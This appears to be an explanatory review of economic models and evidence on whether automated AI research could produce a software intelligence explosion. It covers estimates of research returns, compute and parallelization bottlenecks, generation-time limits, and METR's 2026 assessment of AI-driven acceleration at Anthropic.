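Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors.) For software quality, they used published estimates of how fast each field had become more efficient. They then used a statistical model to produce a range of plausible values for r.

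Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right, are much wider: 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Language models are the most relevant of the three, so this looks like fairly good evidence for acceleration. But the intervals do not account for errors in the method, and the data are crude. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been constant. A count of language papers also misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection that owes a lot to work in computer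 vision.

The true r could be lower because computing power grew very quickly in the years the data cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips each year. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that the transformer brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the same research effort might achieve less.

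There are also reasons to think r is higher. Most estimates cover only pre-training, not progress in post-training or scaffolding. They also don't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could. If AI gets smarter as well as cheaper, its contribution to research might grow faster than a head count would suggest. Ord similarly says that the standard model describes a "labour explosion", which he sees as a rough lower bound because developers could also choose to make the AI more intelligent.

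Other problems could bias the estimates either way. For example, the AI data measure training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends directly on how efficiently models run, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

Ho and Whitfill's second method shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of data. It covers OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 and counts both staff and computing power as research inputs. Each year, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and the number of staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, and staff the remaining third. This puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method also has a gap, because OpenAI benefits from outside research that the figures leave out.

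None of these values includes the effect of holding computing power fixed. With a simple correction for it, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far research labour can substitute for additional computing power.

### Eth and Davidson's case for a higher r

Eth and Davidson collected evidence from a wider range of software before Ho and Whitfill published their estimates. The research group Epoch AI had estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a typical efficiency gain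 of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

They then adjusted for gains that the efficiency figures leave out. Post-training and methods that make a model think faster add to the gains from better training and might double r. New abilities might double it again. Their best guess was therefore an r of roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

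The adjustments have weaker evidence behind them than the measurements do. The case for doubling r to account for post-training rests partly on an informal estimate by Anthropic that gains from post-training are about as large as those from better algorithms. The second doubling is supported by even less data. Without the adjustments, the figures for AI are not far from Ho and Whitfill's.

Eth and Davidson also asked how long r could stay above 1. It has to fall eventually, because there must be a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, and at that limit r is zero. They doubt that the limit lies just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, whereas developers were using close to 10^26 to train the largest models in early 2025. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, training could become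 about a hundred times more efficient. A tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example requires software about 370 times better, so matching the brain's efficiency in 2025 would not have been enough to reach it. But future models will probably use more computing power in training, which would leave more room for improvement, and AI may be able to learn more efficiently than the brain does.

If r falls as researchers use up the good ideas, then the earlier full automation comes, the higher r will be when it does. Eth and Davidson conclude that shorter timelines make a software intelligence explosion more likely.

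Even an r below 1 would allow rapid progress for a while. Eth and Davidson give the example of a first doubling that takes a month, with an r of 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the table, because Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work. The first five doublings still take only about 300 days and make the software roughly 30 times better. They think this is broadly similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today, including the gains from more and better chips, but it would happen when AI could already do everything an AI researcher does. Overseers could find it hard to tell the first year of a fizzle from a modest acceleration.

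### Acceleration before full automation

All of this assumes that AI can do every part of AI research. Eth and Davidson expect a period in which it can do most parts but not all. Once AI handles 95% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which then get twenty times as much human effort as before. Research could become much faster during this period, but it wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating, because each software improvement would add less to total research effort than it would under full automation.

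If r is 1.39, the growth equation implies that research keeps accelerating only if a 1% gain in software quality raises effective research labour by at least 0.72%. If r is 1.2, the threshold is 0.83%. Under full automation, a 1% gain in quality raises labour by 1%, which leaves some room for human bottlenecks.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a similar threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents. They stress that both the data and the model are uncertain, and they see signs that the effect is growing.

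A newer model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), does not assume that AI will ever automate research completely. Tadepalli objects that in the usual equation enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

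In his model, efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for research to keep accelerating, because the slower of the two eventually limits the pace. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, and with three-quarters automated, about 35-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

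Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must be above 1. The efficiency return, which plays the same role as r under full automation, is an estimated 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate is based on the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it in half of its attempts. The evaluation group METR has found that the time horizon doubles every four to seven months. To convert it into the share of research tasks that AI can do, Tadepalli has to assume how common very long tasks are.

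When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, 49% of the runs produced a software intelligence explosion. This is not a complete forecast, because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power for their experiments or for training. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important input to measure. It accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate currently differ by a factor of ten.

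## What could limit the acceleration?

The growth equation has only one input, research labour, but AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, people for whatever AI cannot yet do, and time for each step to finish. If any of these ran short, a company could have millions of automated researchers and get little out of them.

### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher may think of a promising training method in seconds, but testing it still requires training a model. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, so each researcher gets a shrinking share. The same chips also have to run the AI researchers and train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of chips for any of these uses as a separate way the feedback loop could weaken.

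Whitfill and Wu ask whether more labour could make up for a shortage of experiments. It could if researchers who think harder need fewer tests, because they choose them better or learn enough from small models to skip most large tests. Economists would then call labour and computing power substitutes. If every good idea eventually needs a large test, the two are complements, and adding one helps little without adding the other.

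The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. If computing power gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using over 1% more of it per employee, σ is above 1 and computing power and labor are substitutes. If the increase is smaller, σ is below 1 and they are complements. For example, with a σ of 0.5 and equal initial weight on both inputs, even an unlimited supply of researchers could at most double total research effort if the number of chips stayed fixed.

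In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion occurs if r and σ are both above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own.

They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. From how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of renting chips, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes.

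But this treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in every year. Frontier models grew enormously over the decade, so a test that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which counts experiments near the size of the current frontier model instead of raw computing power. It gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

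The answers are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the models got so much bigger. Experiments still took up a growing share of spending, as happens when buyers cannot manage without something.

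Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that its result could be "badly wrong" if it did. They defend the second version by arguing that if the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell sharply. That test is weaker than it looks, because they calculated their figures for research computing power from their figures for training.

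The first version has better data but is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one puts σ below the threshold of 1, or at best near it. At a σ of exactly 1, an explosion needs a higher r than usual. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, r would have to exceed 3, well above their central estimates.

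Much depends on how small a useful experiment can be. If a company can predict how a full-size model will behave from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not change whether an explosion occurs, but a growing one could, if AI kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, though nobody knows how well this will work as frontier models keep growing. They add that some advances in algorithms need no experiments.

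More chips would ease the shortage, and AI could help design and make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for the software loop alone, about 65% for a loop that improves chip technology, and about 80% for one that produces more chips. These estimates are based on judgement, but they suggest that a shortage of computing power might delay acceleration by the years it takes to build factories, but not end it.

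### Data and feedback from the real world

Frontier models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Training on automatically checked answers avoids both problems in mathematics and programming. It also suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. So a shortage of data may limit what the loop produces more than it slows the loop. In biology, for example, the evidence that an idea works may come from slow, noisy and expensive experiments on living things.

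Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at work whose quality no program can score. He adds that training data lack a lot of context, as well as know-how that people cannot put into words. Narayanan's argument that AI has to learn by doing real jobs is strongest for this kind of work. An AI could program far better than any human and still need years of practice in a hospital. Chan and colleagues think that such uneven progress could give society more time to respond. That would be less reassuring if AI advanced fastest in hacking, which is done on computers and gives quick feedback.

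### Tasks that resist automation

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up. If 10% of the work cannot speed up, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, even if the other 90% takes no time. The paper uses this to explain a prediction by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another, research can go at most about ten times faster. More agents would finish the routine work sooner, but they could not shorten the sequence of insights.

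The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the 10% stays fixed. If AI took over nine-tenths of that remainder, the limit would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold, so how fast the remainder shrinks matters a great deal. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

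In one simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. But sceptics doubt the assumption that software research will be fully automated.

Nobody has good data on which parts of AI research will be automated last. Chan and colleagues mention debugging as one candidate. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, provides a way to turn such observations into estimates. Its estimate for each field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A 95% score on a benchmark measures at most the first two of these, and the third may matter most when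 AI can do nearly everything.

### Work that cannot run in parallel

Even if AI could do every task, a company would still have to find useful work for all its researchers at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make its robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The standard growth equation allows for wasted effort, but it still implies that a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress in ten minutes.

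Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or what he calls parallelization technology. This technology includes the tools and methods for dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of a factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. He thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two. With the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate, parallelization technology could become scarcer instead.

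If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual analysis with r still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, full automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. So an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

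AI research is hard to speed up partly because many calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. Adding AI researchers also has limits, because copies of the same model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

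He sees good replies to this. Automated researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without the years of training that people need. That could allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Each copy could also become more intelligent, and developers should eventually be able to make the copies think differently from one another. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that hundreds of agents can already cooperate, though that is far fewer than twenty million.

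Trammell does not claim that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. He wants someone to measure them by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

### Why the length of each round matters

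The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small advance immediately made all the researchers a little better. In practice, AI helps build a successor, which can contribute only once it exists. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that whether growth could ever become infinite depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to build each successor.

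If each round of improvement adds a finite amount, a system can reach infinity by a given date only by completing infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Suppose instead that every round takes 90 days, so that four fit into a year. Even if each round made the system a thousand times better, it would be a trillion times better after a year, which is extremely fast but still finite. The total would also stay finite if the gains grew from one round to the next, or if the rounds got shorter but never fell below some minimum length.

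The rounds of improvement also have to shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about the time scale of AI in 1985. Computing speeds had long been doubling at a steady rate. If AI did the work behind those doublings, each one would make the AI researchers run twice as fast and so halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third half a year, and all the later ones together another half-year, so infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and infinitely many rounds could never be completed.

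Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about taking infinitely many steps in a finite time. The gains from all the rounds must add up to more than any finite amount, which he calls the boundlessness condition. Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the lengths of the rounds shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, no gain per round is large enough to produce infinite growth in finite time. If they shrink slightly faster, enough for their total to be finite, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are sufficient.

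In the continuous model, any r above 1 leads to infinity, but in Ord's model the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points. The measure would be about 310 times higher after a year, but it would be finite then and at every later date. Someone who knew only the standard equation might look at the first three months and conclude that the measure was heading for infinity.

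A falling doubling time therefore doesn't show that a company has found a way to shorten its rounds. The ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' example takes half a month. A company could reach that pace by shortening its rounds to two weeks and doubling software quality in each, or by keeping two-month rounds and improving quality sixteenfold in each.

### From explosion to plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement needs some minimum time. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do all the research and AI ability grows exponentially. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Finally, the room for improvement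 runs out and ability plateaus.

The table uses invented numbers for illustration. The first round takes 90 days, each later one takes 10% less time, and no round can take less than seven days.

| Round | Length of the round | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 90 days |
| 5 | 59 days | 369 days |
| 10 | 35 days | 586 days |
| 15 | 21 days | 715 days |
| 20 | 12 days | 791 days |
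| 24 | 8 days | 828 days |
| 26 and later | 7 days | a further week each |

About five rounds fit into the first year, about eleven into the second, and another eight into the next hundred days. The rounds reach the floor after about 24 of them, or 2.3 years, and then come about 13 times as often as at the start. They continue at that rate past day 900, by which time infinitely many rounds would have taken place without the floor.

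Progress in the steady phase could still be very fast. If every round improves the system by 20%, its quality roughly doubles each year at the original pace. With weekly rounds, the same 20% compounds to about a 13,000-fold improvement a year. That rate could not last long before reaching some other limit. Ord suggests the limit might come from the laws of physics, silicon chips, neural networks as a method, a lack of training data, or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. So an explosion could end well short of the best possible intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels.

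### Does retraining set the floor?

Pre-training a frontier model is the most obvious candidate for a step with a long minimum duration. Chan and colleagues call training runs the most significant of the slow steps and note that they can currently take three months or more. If every real improvement required a new model trained from scratch, 20 million researchers could complete only about four rounds of improvement a year, however brilliant they became, because they would have to wait for each training run to finish.

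Better algorithms can shorten a training run, and Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep speeding up their own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. But a company can use each gain in efficiency only once. If training becomes four times as efficient, a twelve-week run can shrink to three weeks and produce a model of the same ability, or stay at twelve weeks and produce a better one. Cutting a run from 90 days to seven through efficiency alone would require a 13-fold gain. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use, that would take about 17 months, and the final model would be no more capable than the first.

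Automated researchers might find such gains much faster, but there is little evidence of that so far. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. It would take about 69 improvements of that size to halve training time. Ord expects that training times would eventually reach a limit that better methods could not lower.

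The other reply is that developers need not retrain from scratch, since post-training and changes to the scaffolding can take days or less. Such changes may not be enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. Ord doubts that the quickest loops can go far alone, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go.

In practice, a company would probably make quick improvements to its current model while the next one trains. It would then have two generation times, a short one for small steps and a long one for large steps. Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report both the time for pre-training and the time for post-training with automatically checked answers.

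On the present evidence, retraining looks more likely to slow an explosion than to block it, because the length of a training run limits how often a new generation appears but not how much better it is. Suppose each round still takes three months and brings as much progress as a year does now. Two years of progress would then take six months, which fits the definition of an intelligence explosion.

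*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. It compares how strongly AI speeds up AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When research is very productive, the length of the development cycle becomes one of the main limits on how fast progress can amplify itself. The rising difficulty of research can later end the acceleration. The paper also finds that an industry can be self-amplifying even when no single company is, as long as improvements spread between companies. A regulator who checked each company separately and found its feedback too weak to cause acceleration could therefore miss acceleration across the industry.

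### Fast without being infinite

Ord's theorem is limited reassurance, because it rules out only a mathematical extreme. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. This would only require each round to take a tenth as long as before and bring the same gain, with no need for an infinite series or an r above 1.

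Infinite growth on some measure also would not have to mean infinite intelligence. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures would be infinite, but it would only be perfectly reliable at that task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, and could rise without limit while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

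The harder problem is recognising an explosion while it is happening. In Ord's model, nobody can tell from a stretch of data whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on how later rounds behave. Close to the dividing lines, small differences in the inputs lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI ability are rough. Suppose a developer had completed ten rounds in 19 months, with their length falling from 90 days to 35. Its records would look much the same whether the minimum length of a round was 30 days or three.

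## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Outsiders rarely see the internal records that would show whether an AI company is speeding up. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, study some of these records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside evidence so far on how much AI is speeding up its own development.

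Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team was not unanimous. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

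### Eleven weeks of records

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not test Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them.

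The main measurement is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improved on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access in place of a release date. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Three unreleased models make it more plausible that Anthropic's development has sped up lastingly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who knew only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

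### Why the estimate is so uncertain

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that an index of ability has no natural unit. To combine many benchmarks into one score, METR has to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and a different assumption stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Depending on the assumption, the same results give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

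The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, that error could account for part of the measured acceleration. A period of unusually slow progress before late 2025 would also make the later increase look larger than it is.

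Benchmarks are also getting less useful, because the newest models already do very well on many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say only that something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it.

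Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that withholding the details makes the work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as calling them commercially sensitive and a possible "road map for others to go faster". That worry is reasonable, since publishing the most effective methods could speed up the whole industry, but a regulator could read the evidence without publishing it.

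METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

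METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If that pace has doubled from 1 to 2, other factors account for 0.2 of the increase, so the pace without AI would now be 1.2. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other causes besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument that AI has played a larger part since then, because a hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

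The argument is weaker for hiring than for a single breakthrough, because a company can keep hiring. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the company's staff had no consensus on AI's share. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That could be compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company also spends money on staff, data and experiments.

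The doubling has better support than the 80% because it comes from scores that METR could plot and analyse in several ways. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

### Why Anthropic gave lower figures

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

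In April 2026 Anthropic considered itself "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the doubling threshold.

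Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September, still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, it put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

Timing explains little of the gap between these figures and METR's, since METR finished only five weeks after the Opus card came out, hardly enough time for the underlying pace to change much. Differences in the data explain a bit more: METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

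Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends most on how the threshold is defined. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone raises the pace to only about 1.7. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's central figures and still deny that AI alone has doubled the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, instead reads the policy as requiring that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause. On that reading, Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

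Anthropic moved towards her position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before, Anthropic says that this model has not met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

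### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic's measures of automation give much larger numbers than two. The company said that in May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, which is code that engineers accept into the shared codebase. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

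Even if AI-written code were perfect, research would not go eight times faster, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half of a five-day week coding, and Claude starts writing 80% of that code instantly while the researcher writes the rest at the old speed. Coding then takes half a day instead of two and a half, but the other work still takes two and a half days. The week's work now takes three days, which is about 1.7 times as fast. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would still be at most twice as fast.

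That calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they change what they try when code is quicker to write. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic formula to account for coding being only part of a researcher's work. If code output rises by a factor of M, and coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, total output rises by a factor of M^β. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, each researcher produces about 2.8 times as much, assuming AI helps only with coding.

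Kwa then varied how well extra code can replace other work, and the gain per researcher stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute, researchers need little extra code, so they would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding far faster (about 23 times, in one of his cases), which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a speed-up of about five times is enough to produce eight times the code.

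Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not increase. Using a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raises the gain per researcher to the power of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes the company's research about 1.8 times as fast. To double the company's pace, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The most obvious weakness is that AI may write longer code. If it needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, and also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate per researcher drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. By the same formula, the company's pace would then be about 1.4 to 1.5 times what it was.

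Employees give a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In an earlier METR trial that Kwa describes, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

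In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR's own survey of AI users (METR, 2026) distinguishes speed, the difference in how long a task takes, from value, which is what a person, their team or their managers would find useful. An employee who builds a dashboard twenty times faster than before has gained a lot of speed, but not much value if nobody needed the dashboard.

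| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | about 12 times what it would be without AI | October 2026 |
| Output per researcher, in Kwa's main calculation | about 2.8 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
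| Overall research pace, in Kwa's main calculation | about 1.8 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Pace of progress in Anthropic's models, as METR estimates it | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | October 2026 |

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision, a measure closer to research itself. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so errors in their judgement could affect the result.

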